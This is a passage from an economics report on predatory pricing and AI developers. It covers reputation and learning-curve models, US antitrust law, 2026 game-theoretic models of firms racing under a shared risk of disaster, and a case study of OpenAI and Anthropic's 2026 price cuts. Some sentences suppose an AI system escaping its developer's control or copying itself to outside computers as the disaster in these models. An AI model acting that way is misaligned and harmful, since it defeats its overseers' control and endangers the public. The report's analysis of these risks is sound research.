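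Bolton, Brodley and Riordan doubt that a contract excusing losses caused by a price war would solve this problem, because lenders often cannot tell those losses from ones caused by bad management, and proving the difference in court is expensive and uncertain. Safety spending probably makes the cause of a loss even harder to identify. If a developer misses its sales target after a two-month testing delay, its investors may blame the delay when the real cause was a rival's prices.

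The same three economists give an example from cable television in Sacramento in the 1980s. A newcomer with $6 million laid cables past 5,000 homes, the first step towards a market of 400,000. The monopolist cut its prices drastically, and the newcomer signed up only 170 homes, about 3%, when it needed 25–30% to break even. After eight months it stopped connecting customers. Its main backers were wealthy and had a bank credit line, but they did not want to risk more of their own money in a business they didn't know. The newcomer sued, and the case settled for $12 million. A firm with wealthy backers can therefore still lose a price war if those backers lose confidence.

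An AI developer that depends on repeated funding rounds is exposed in the same way, especially if rivals can tell from its published accounts when it will need money. A developer whose operations bring in cash, as Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026, is harder to attack this way because it depends less on investors.

### Fighting for a reputation

A firm may also fight at a loss in one market to frighten off rivals in others. The game theorist Reinhard Selten found a problem with this idea, and economists call the problem the chain-store paradox. Suppose a chain has a monopoly in 20 towns and faces one possible entrant in each, one town after another. An entrant gains half a unit if the chain gives way and loses half a unit if the chain fights. The chain gains nothing by giving way and loses one unit by fighting. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain gives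 way. The entrants know this, so a fight in the 19th town would not deter anyone either. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so the chain never fights.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption so that entrants think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. Even if that chance is one in a thousand, entrants stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

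The number ten comes from how often entrants can double their estimate of the chance that the chain enjoys fighting. An entrant will take the risk only if the chain seems at least as likely to give way as to fight, so if the chain fights, later entrants at least double that estimate. Ten doublings would raise an estimate of one in a thousand above 100 percent, so at most ten entrants can find the risk worth taking. A chain that hates fighting will therefore fight in the early towns, because giving way once would reveal its weakness to all later entrants.

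Milgrom and Roberts similarly concluded in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that a price war against an early entrant can pay off even if the war itself loses money. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the entrant also has a reputation to protect, and the result closely resembles a war of attrition.

In AI, the equivalent of the towns could be products. A developer might sell coding tools at a loss to deter start-ups from challenging its chatbot. If some of the start-ups that stay out would have spent more on safety than the incumbent, the market loses that spending even though no firm has left.

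### Low prices that build experience

Some firms sell below cost because they learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more. Suppose a developer spends $2 to serve a million tokens, but after a quadrillion tokens its engineers will have learned to do it for $1.50. If it charges $1.80 at first, it loses $200 million on the first quadrillion tokens and then saves $500 million on every further quadrillion, so the low price is profitable even if no rival leaves.

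The same low price can also hurt a rival by taking away customers it would have learned from. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan analysed how a firm that is ahead on experience can price aggressively both to extend its lead and to make its rival give up. David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and Yaroslav Kryukov separated the two motives in a 2014 model by splitting the benefit of a sale into the advantage a firm gains and the advantage it denies its rival. They found that making firms ignore the predatory motives could remove the most aggressive price wars, but also much ordinary competition.

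Bolton, Brodley and Riordan define a predatory price as one that maximises profit only because it excludes or weakens competitors. By that definition, the $1.80 price is not predatory if the savings alone justify it. They would let a firm defend a low price as a way to learn, but only if it could not learn in a less harmful way and kept the price low no longer than necessary. They treat network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, in much the same way.

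A developer that releases its model two months late because of safety tests also starts learning from customers two months late, so its costs may stay higher after the tests are over. How much this matters depends on how much developers learn from serving customers. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that user data is no longer central to improving AI systems because of recent advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

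### Rich entrants and venture money

The predator may itself be a newcomer. A company with large profits elsewhere can enter a market and sell below cost for as long as its main business covers the losses. If N belonged to a parent that earned $100 billion a year and was willing to cover N's losses, N would not run out of money, and S could not outlast it by saving $55 billion or any other fixed sum. If the rich parent owned the firm that invests in safety instead, that firm would have the advantage.

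The best-known case in software is Microsoft's attack on Netscape. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, describe how Microsoft responded to Netscape's popular web browser by including its own with Windows for free. Microsoft also gave its browser away to Macintosh owners, so that nobody could build a business selling browsers. Microsoft could rely on income from Windows, but Netscape needed income from its browser to pay for research, and its business collapsed. The US government later won an antitrust case against Microsoft, which had also restricted Netscape's distribution.

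Chan and colleagues find that an AI developer without another source of income is in one respect worse off than Netscape was. An extra copy of a browser costs almost nothing, but every AI answer costs money to serve. Giving answers away therefore favours companies that can cover the cost from other businesses. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, while OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing power from outside, partly from competitors. But people often use several AI products at once, so one firm is less likely to take the whole market.

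A company can also give its model away, as Meta did with Llama. Users then pay for the chips that run it, so the company spends little beyond the cost of training. Rivals whose models are no better can't charge much more than it costs to run the free one, which leaves them little money for training or safety.

Start-ups can fund predatory pricing with money from investors. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes one such strategy. Venture capitalists give a start-up a large amount of cash, and it sells below cost until its rivals leave. The venture capitalists then sell their shares to investors who expect high prices later. They make money even if the high prices never come, as long as the buyers believe they will.

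The main case is Uber, which raised about $24 billion privately and used it to subsidise fares and drivers' pay. In New York, the share of trips taken with ride-hailing apps rather than taxis rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public, and it did not report an operating profit until 2023. Benchmark, an early investor, still made about $5.8 billion.

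Uber's low fares alone don't prove predation, since many riders preferred an app to hailing a cab. Wansley and Weinstein reply that taxi companies and Lyft had similar apps, and that Uber had to keep subsidising rides to hold its share. Lyft still had about a quarter of the national ride-hailing market in 2023, so Uber had not driven out its closest rival.

If they are right, the reward for winning an AI price war may be larger than future profits justify. Investors who plan to sell their shares in two years care about the share price then, and may fund losses that a permanent owner would not. Their money can keep both careful and careless developers in business longer, but it favours spending that quickly produces growth.

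### Does predation pay?

In 1958 John McGee, a Chicago School economist, argued that predatory pricing is usually irrational. He had read the trial record of the Standard Oil case, the classic example of a large company using low prices to drive out small rivals, and found little evidence that Standard Oil had done this.

McGee argued that a dominant firm loses more in a price war than its smaller rivals. If the predator has 75% of the market, its rivals have 25%, and all of them lose the same amount on each sale, the predator loses three times as much as its rivals combined. It would need three times their cash to last as long. Its low price also attracts customers, which raises its market share and increases its losses. The rivals can close temporarily and reopen when prices rise, and if they don't reopen, another firm may enter. McGee added that a company rich enough to win a price war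 could instead buy its rivals and collect monopoly profits immediately. He also objected that the theory assumes the predator is already dominant, so it cannot explain how the firm became dominant.

Most of the models above are replies to McGee. Investors may abandon the smaller firm even though it loses less, predation in one market can raise profits in several others, and a firm without a monopoly can fund predation with venture capital. A firm can also combine predation with buying its rivals. According to Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, American Tobacco secretly controlled companies that sold cheaply in its rivals' territory, which forced the rivals to sell out at depressed prices. They add that a failed firm's assets may be too small for a buyer to compete with, and that the buyer may have the same trouble raising money.

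The historical evidence on predatory pricing is hard to interpret. Roland Koller studied about two dozen American court cases and judged that firms had attempted predation in seven and succeeded in four. Zerbe and Cooper later studied many of the same cases along with newer ones, and found predation in 27 of 40. Both studies relied on lawsuits that produced a full trial record, so they missed victims who settled, sold out or raised their prices as the predator wanted. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan also note that the law was very strict for much of Koller's period, which may have deterred firms from attempting predation.

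McGee's strongest point for AI is probably the one about new entrants. Suppose N wins after a five-year price war. At 10% interest, its losses of $10 billion a year have grown to about $65 billion, and it needs nearly four years of its $20 billion annual profit to recover them. Goldstein and Salib observe that training the best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a new rival ended N's high profits after six months, N would recover only about $10 billion.

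N would have more time if its customers could not easily leave. Chan and colleagues note that consumers switch between AI products easily, but businesses may be slower to switch once they have built a model into their systems and trained staff to use it. Buyers who need the best model may also find a six-month-old one a poor substitute.

### The American legal test

A developer that believes a rival is trying to drive it out with low prices could sue, but in the United States it would probably lose. The Supreme Court held in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993) that the plaintiff must show both that the rival priced below an appropriate measure of its own costs and that the rival could realistically expect to recoup its losses, with interest, by raising prices later.

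The facts of the case show how hard the second requirement is to meet. A small cigarette maker had introduced cheap cigarettes in plain packets. Brown & Williamson copied them and sold them for 18 months at less than its average variable cost, the cost per unit without fixed expenses such as buildings. The smaller company gave in and raised its prices, and the list price of the plain cigarettes rose by 71%. The Court still found recoupment too unlikely, because Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the market and could recover its losses only if the other big producers kept their prices high too, without any agreement to do so. Over the next six years, according to Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, defendants won 34 of 37 reported predatory pricing cases, and the other three settled.

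The Court wanted to avoid punishing firms for cutting prices, which is what competition is supposed to make them do. It also relied on the view that predation is "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". A speaker at *Competition Snuffed Out*, a U.S. Federal Trade Commission event, objected that this view did not rest on strong evidence. *Predatory Pricing and Antitrust Law*, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, defends the recoupment requirement. Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to abolish it or, failing that, to let a plaintiff satisfy it by proving that investors bought the predator's shares because they expected recoupment.

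The cost requirement would be a particular problem for a firm that invests in safety. Suppose again that serving a million tokens costs N $2 and S $2.50, because S runs an extra safety check. If N charges $2.40 and S matches it, S loses money on every token, but N's price is above its own serving cost. Training is mostly a fixed cost, so N could price above average variable cost and still fail to earn back billions of dollars in training costs. The Supreme Court did not settle which measure of cost to use. If a court chose one that included training, N's price might count as below cost, but S would still have to prove recoupment.

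Recoupment would be hard to prove as long as new competitors can catch up within months. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage, partly because developers usually have non-exclusive partnerships with several large technology companies that compete with one another. Whether any of the 2026 price cuts were predatory depends on the costs and plans of the firms that made them.

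## Models of AI firms racing under a shared risk of disaster

In the price wars described so far, the firm that lasts longest wins the prize, no matter how careless its rival was. This changes if one firm's carelessness could cause a disaster that ruins every firm, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. A firm that invests in safety could then have enough cash to outlast its rival and still lose everything because of the rival's mistake.

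Suppose N cuts corners on safety during its price war with S, creating a 5% chance each year of a disaster that would end both businesses. In the simplest war of attrition, this danger wouldn't make either firm leave sooner. Each firm is indifferent between staying and leaving because it expects its future losses to cancel out its future winnings, so a disaster would cost it nothing on average. At the exit rates found earlier, 0.058 and 0.050 a year, the disaster has a 32% chance of happening before either firm leaves. S can't reduce that chance by spending more on the safety of its own models.

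Economists started from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each may skimp on safety to finish first. Four papers from 2026 develop this idea and disagree about whether competition makes firms more careless.

### How far two firms will go

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of this may grow as the technology becomes more powerful. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped they can keep earning profits safely.

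A firm deciding whether to go on compares two rates. Going on a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also brings some chance of losing them all. The firm stops once

proportional gain in profit from advancing ≤ disaster rate

The gain from advancing depends on how advanced the rival is, so Fudenberg and Koh calculate it for two cases, which give an upper and a lower limit on how far the leading firm goes. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. Neither firm goes past this point if each can see immediately what the other does, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice, have no reason to continue alone, and stop too. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Such a firm gains less from advancing, so at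 least one of two real competitors will always get at least that far.

In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. Two equally advanced firms get half each, and a firm that is one year ahead gets 73%. A year of development also makes the whole market worth about a third more to the firm that does it, a growth rate of 0.3. For a firm level with its rival, the chance to take market share adds another 0.5, so the total gain is 0.8 a year. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially, reaching 0.2 × e^(0.4t) after t years. The upper limit is therefore the time at which

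0.2 × e^(0.4t) = 0.8

t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5 years

The lower limit is 1.9 years. Both firms would be better off stopping much earlier. If they could bind themselves to stop together, neither would gain market share by continuing, so only the 0.3 would count, and they would stop after one year.

| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping time for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
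| Lower limit when they compete | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit when they compete | 3.5 | 78% |

The model can have several equilibria between these limits. In the one that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this example, both firms go to the upper limit. Competition then raises the chance of disaster from 22% to 78%, although both firms are rational and each can see exactly what the other is doing.

The result depends on the danger ending when development does. If a powerful model remained dangerous after both firms had stopped, stopping would protect them only from a further increase in the risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms would then respond to how fast the risk was growing, not how high it already was. With the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm cannot restart after stopping. If it could, the threat of restarting might make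 both firms stop earlier, or it might keep them racing past the upper limit.

### When firms can't see or trust each other

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. A firm that stops on those terms needs its rivals to notice. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

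Their example for this case is a more dangerous race, with a constant disaster rate of 1 a year, so that a disaster takes one year on average. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year, and a rival's advance lowers it at a rate of 25%. At an interest rate of 10%, the firm's choices are worth the following multiples of its current yearly profit:

| | Rival takes a year on average to notice | Rival takes a month on average to notice |
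|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 |
| Go on until the rival is seen to have stopped, if it stops now | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Stop first | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Stopping first is much better than racing until the disaster, but stopping second is better still, because the second firm gets ahead before it learns that the race is over. Each firm therefore waits for the other to stop, which makes the race a war of attrition. The firm that stops first stays in business, so the firms are competing for a technological lead rather than survival. Faster detection shortens the war of attrition by reducing the reward for holding out, from 2.2 years' profit to about half a year's in the table. If detection took more than 15 years on average, racing until the disaster would also be an equilibrium.

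Trust matters as well. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, and each takes two years on average to notice a stop. There are then three zones:

- If each firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being rational, both always race until the disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race on. Each would stop at an agreed time, but neither would go first.
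- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because, in the example, a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race to disaster. Faster detection can also lead firms to race when they might otherwise have stopped. At a trust level of about 8%, two rational firms may stop together if detection takes three years. If it takes one year, they always race, because each would rather wait and check that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and a joint stop is possible again.

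The older models of AI races deal with a different kind of information, which is how capable each rival is. In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a later model in which public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A developer could therefore reduce the danger by proving that it had stopped, but increase it by revealing that it was close behind.

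### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Firms can also respond to competition by changing how they spend a fixed budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

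There is also a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above it, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms outside the race too, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The winner of the race gains $100 billion if its AGI is safe, but every developer loses $100 billion if it is unsafe. The chance of disaster is the square of the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that spent 40% on speed has a 16% chance of causing one. If it spent everything on speed, a developer working alone would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with a small budget and one year with a large budget. The interest rate is 10%. The last column shows each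 developer's average gain or loss when AGI arrives.

| Developers | Chance of disaster, small budgets | Chance of disaster, large budgets | Share spent on speed, large budgets | Average result per developer, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 12.0% | 35% | +$32 billion |
| 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 41% | $0 |
| 10 | 18.0% | 18.3% | 43% | −$10 billion |

The critical number here is five. With ten developers, each loses $10 billion on average. But a developer that dropped out would lose about $18 billion, because it would have no chance of winning and the other nine would still cause a disaster 18% of the time.

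The table also shows why more money can either raise or lower the risk. Two developers both want AGI soon because they expect to profit from it. Larger budgets would bring it soon anyway, so they can spend a smaller share on speed. Ten developers would each prefer AGI to arrive later, so they have a reason to hold back on speed. With larger budgets, AGI arrives so quickly that holding back delays it only a little, so they hold back less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at the critical number of firms. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they make it safer only if there are few enough firms.

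One of the three, Polborn, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two competitors can be the most dangerous number, and adding more makes them less reckless. The conclusions differ because any competitor in Polborn's model can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins, while in the example above only the winner can.

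When one of N equal competitors loosens its safeguards slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. If any developer can cause the disaster, the added risk is the same regardless of the number of competitors, so loosening safeguards becomes less attractive as the field grows. If only the winner can cause it, a developer's looser safeguards add risk only when that developer wins, which happens half the time with two competitors, a fifth of the time with five and a tenth with ten. The gain divided by the risk then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, so developers are more reckless in larger fields.

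Polborn's assumption that the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone seems closer to reality if a laboratory can lose control of a model that never becomes a commercial success. Under this assumption, a firm that is more careful than its least careful competitor gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all firms adopt the same safeguards. Having no safeguards is always one possible equilibrium, and the firm that most wants to win determines how strict a shared standard can be. This is purely adaptation, because the careful firms lower their standards even though they are in no danger of running out of money.

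### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Computing power can be used for both safety and performance, so a change in its price affects both. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each firm buys computing power and divides it between the two. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the computing power spent on safety and fall as the model becomes more capable. Three numbers describe this: α is how strongly safety responds to computing power, β is how strongly performance responds, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a firm doubles its spending on both,

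odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% when θ is 2. Among identical firms, therefore, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β. A price war among chip makers or cloud providers could make AI development safer or more dangerous, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

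A very large subsidy to one firm can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, since rivals can no longer compete and the firm can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, even if it goes to the firm that fears disaster more. Its rival may cut safety spending to keep up, and the more careful firm may not be able to make up the difference. Jensen and colleagues find that in many cases it would be safer to subsidise the less careful firm, which could then compete less aggressively.

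This bears on the deep pockets of the previous section. A rich parent can keep a safety-investing firm in the market, but this doesn't necessarily make the market safer unless the firm gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. (Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of numbers and did not prove them in general.)

### Releasing a model too early or too late

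The models above leave out when firms choose to release a finished product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. A system that turns out to be unsafe causes harm at first, but its maker can then withdraw it and leave the market. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

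Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. In each period, the whole market is worth $10 billion to firms with safe systems, and an unsafe system that served the whole market would cost its maker $50 billion in liability. Releasing early then loses $2 billion on average in the first period:

80% × $10 billion − 20% × $50 billion = −$2 billion

With perfect testing, the two firms would make the most money combined if both waited. But a firm that goes first gains market share later if both systems turn out to be safe, which happens 72% of the time when their risks are partly linked (a correlation of 0.5).

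| Share that an early firm keeps | Average gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.7 billion | Both wait |
| 70% | $1.4 billion | Both wait or both release early |
| 80% | $2.2 billion | Both release early |

At 80%, the gain exceeds the $2 billion loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 70%, the gain is too small to justify going first. But if the rival releases early, the two share the market and the loss, so following costs only $1 billion, less than the $1.4 billion at stake. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". In both cases, each firm ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited.

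Developers are more likely to release early when their systems' risks are linked. If two developers build on similar methods and one system is safe, the other probably is too. A firm that releases early can therefore expect to face a competitor later, which gives it more reason to secure customers first.

Firms can also wait longer than would maximize their combined profits. This happens when testing is imperfect and one firm can learn from the other's release. Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, tests catch 85% of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases first keeps only 55% of the market. If both release early, each makes $3 billion on average. If only one does, it makes $2.4 billion, while the other learns from that release whether its own system is safe and makes $3.6 billion. Each firm would rather let the other go first, so both wait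 and make only $2.6 billion each.

Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms release earlier than is best for their joint profits when risk is moderate, and later than is best when risk is higher. When risk is higher still, they wait, and waiting is best for their joint profits. The public may bear far more harm than the firms pay for, so a delay that lowers joint profits could still be good for everyone else.

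This model gives a more optimistic picture of learning from accidents than Fudenberg and Koh's, because it assumes a company can withdraw a bad system before it does more damage. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but less so for an AI system that has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

### When business customers pay for safety

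Competition has a more favourable effect in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models one AI supplier and several competing businesses that use its AI model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The paper covers everyday errors like toxic replies or bad legal advice, not catastrophes. These errors cost the businesses money through fines and reputational damage, and both the businesses and the supplier can reduce them with more safety training.

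A travel agency that reduces its chatbot's errors lowers its own costs, so it can expand and win customers from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they merely move from one firm to another. In Tsoy's model, the value of a cost reduction to one business, compared with its value to the industry, is

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of businesses and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five businesses and γ = 0.8, the ratio is about 3.7. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of errors, each business collects about 1.9 times as much as would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's profit comparison leaves out harm that customers suffer from the errors, so the extra spending may still benefit the public.

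The supplier has the opposite problem. Its safety training helps all the businesses at once, but it pays for the training before it negotiates their fees, so the businesses can bargain to keep much of the benefit. If the supplier gets half of the benefit through a subscription fee, it has only half the incentive to invest. When its general safety data is also less useful to the businesses than their own, its investment can fall to about a quarter of the best level for the industry. The businesses would gain by jointly paying the supplier to do more, but they do not do so when each negotiates separately.

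Even here, stronger competition doesn't always increase safety. Each business spends more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole, but more rivals also reduce its sales and therefore how much it can save by preventing errors, so total spending may fall. So although buyers may well be willing to pay for safeguards that protect them, a developer that sells models to businesses may receive too little of the benefit to cover the added cost of safety.

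### What happens when a firm can go bankrupt

None of the four 2026 models centres on a price war that bankrupts a firm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits after they stop. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how firms divide their resources, and Choi and colleagues leave price competition out of their main model. Tsoy assumes that AI cuts costs too little for one business to drive out the others. The four papers therefore cover how firms adapt in much more depth than which firms survive.

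The risk of bankruptcy could make it harder for a developer to stop racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can stop first because it will still be in business when its rival notices. Suppose instead that a developer loses customers once it stops improving its models and has enough cash for six months. If its rival takes a year to notice and respond, the developer will fail before the rival stops, so it would keep racing even if it fully trusted the rival to follow. A developer with two years' cash could afford to stop.

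## OpenAI against Anthropic: the price war of 2026

The models so far describe invented firms. In the second half of 2026, two real ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, repeatedly cut prices while competing for many of the same business customers. Anthropic published its accounts in October, before selling shares to the public, and journalists obtained many of OpenAI's figures, so we can check how well the models fit.

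### Prices from June to September

By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic among businesses, many of which were complaining about the cost of AI. On June 10 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic but had not yet decided (Reuters, *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic*, 2026). According to Bonggolto's *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (2026), OpenAI was thinking of cutting prices before Anthropic could.

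Customers pay one price for input, the text they send, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. They pay much less for cached input, the parts of a conversation that the model has already processed. Cached input matters most for coding agents, programs that work through a software task in many steps, because they resend the whole conversation at each step.

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices per million tokens below. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical coding job that uses 10 million tokens of cached input, 100,000 of new input and 50,000 of output.

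| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $7.00 |
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $1.40 |
| July 24 | Anthropic Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $6.75 |
| July 30 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.28 |
| August 21 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $5.40 |
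| September 1 | Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 |
| September 3 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $13.50 |
| September 22 | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $2.70 |
| September 22 | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.14 |
| September 22 | Anthropic Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $3.40 |
| September 29 | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $1.70 |

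OpenAI made the first big cut on July 30, reducing the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%. It also cut the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and left Sol's price unchanged. On August 10, Anthropic dropped its plan to raise the low launch price of Sonnet 5 ($2 for input and $10 for output) and made that price permanent. OpenAI then discounted Sol for three months.

Anthropic next cut the price of cached input. Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but its cached input cost a quarter as much, which brings the cost of the coding job down from $13.50 to $6.00. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, but its replacement a week later performed about as well as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and cost an eighth as much for the coding job.

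Between June and the end of September, the cost of the job fell by 76% on OpenAI's Sol models, and it fell by half from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. (This assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is only roughly true.)

Woolf sees a tit-for-tat in these dates. That seems right for prices, which a company can change in an afternoon, but neither company could have built its September 22 model in response to the other's. The largest cut was probably not aimed mainly at Anthropic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its V4 Flash model in April at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. The coding job costs about 6 cents at those prices, and OpenAI was about to launch Luna at $1.40 for the same job. Customers can also download DeepSeek's models and run them without buying from DeepSeek. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to a larger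 DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes pressure on both American companies to prove that their models justify higher prices than the Chinese ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* notes that Google sells a cheap model in the same bracket, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Cheaper computing or sales at a loss

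A developer can lower its price because serving has become cheaper, or because it will accept a smaller margin or a loss. Both companies credit efficiency. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5 but gives no figure. According to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI used its own model to rewrite the software that runs on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also used the model to improve how the system generates tokens, which made that step over 15% more efficient.

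If these are separate gains and apply fully to Luna, the cost of serving it fell to 0.80/1.15, or about 70% of what it had been. Its price fell to 20%. The new price therefore covers the serving cost only if

old serving cost × 0.70 ≤ old price × 0.20

old serving cost ≤ 29% of the old price

Either OpenAI was charging about three and a half times its serving cost for Luna in June, or it started selling Luna at a loss in July. A markup that large is possible for a small model. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, and it may not have passed on those savings before. DeepSeek's still lower prices suggest that small models are cheap to run, unless DeepSeek loses money on them too.

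The nearest evidence for Anthropic is PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), which estimates that the company's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, so each dollar of sales cost about 56 cents to provide. If Opus 5 earned this average margin, halving its price would bring in 50 cents for service that cost 56 cents to provide. Anthropic would then need to cut its serving cost by about 11% to avoid a loss, and by half to keep its old margin.

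Neither company's third-quarter results can settle the matter, because the September 22 prices applied for only the last nine days of the quarter. Fourth-quarter results will be the first to show the full effect of those prices.

### Is any of it predatory?

An American court would ask whether a company priced below an appropriate measure of its cost, and whether it could realistically recoup the loss later. OpenAI's overall losses do not answer the question about cost. Of the $34 billion it spent in 2025, about $19 billion went on research and development and almost $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. That leaves about $9 billion for everything else, including serving customers, against revenue of $13 billion. On these figures OpenAI's sales covered their direct costs in 2025, and its loss came from research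 and marketing. (The comparison would look worse if OpenAI counts some of the cost of serving free users as marketing.)

Luna's price in July is the most likely to have been below cost, and a plaintiff with access to OpenAI's internal accounts might prove it. Recoupment would be much harder to prove. To recover its losses on Luna, OpenAI would have to raise the price well above cost, and customers could then switch to Google or to a DeepSeek model running on somebody else's chips. OpenAI's reported wish to win customers from Anthropic does not help a plaintiff either, since every firm that cuts prices wants to win customers from its rivals. On the public evidence, no price cut in 2026 meets both parts of the test.

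### The two companies' accounts

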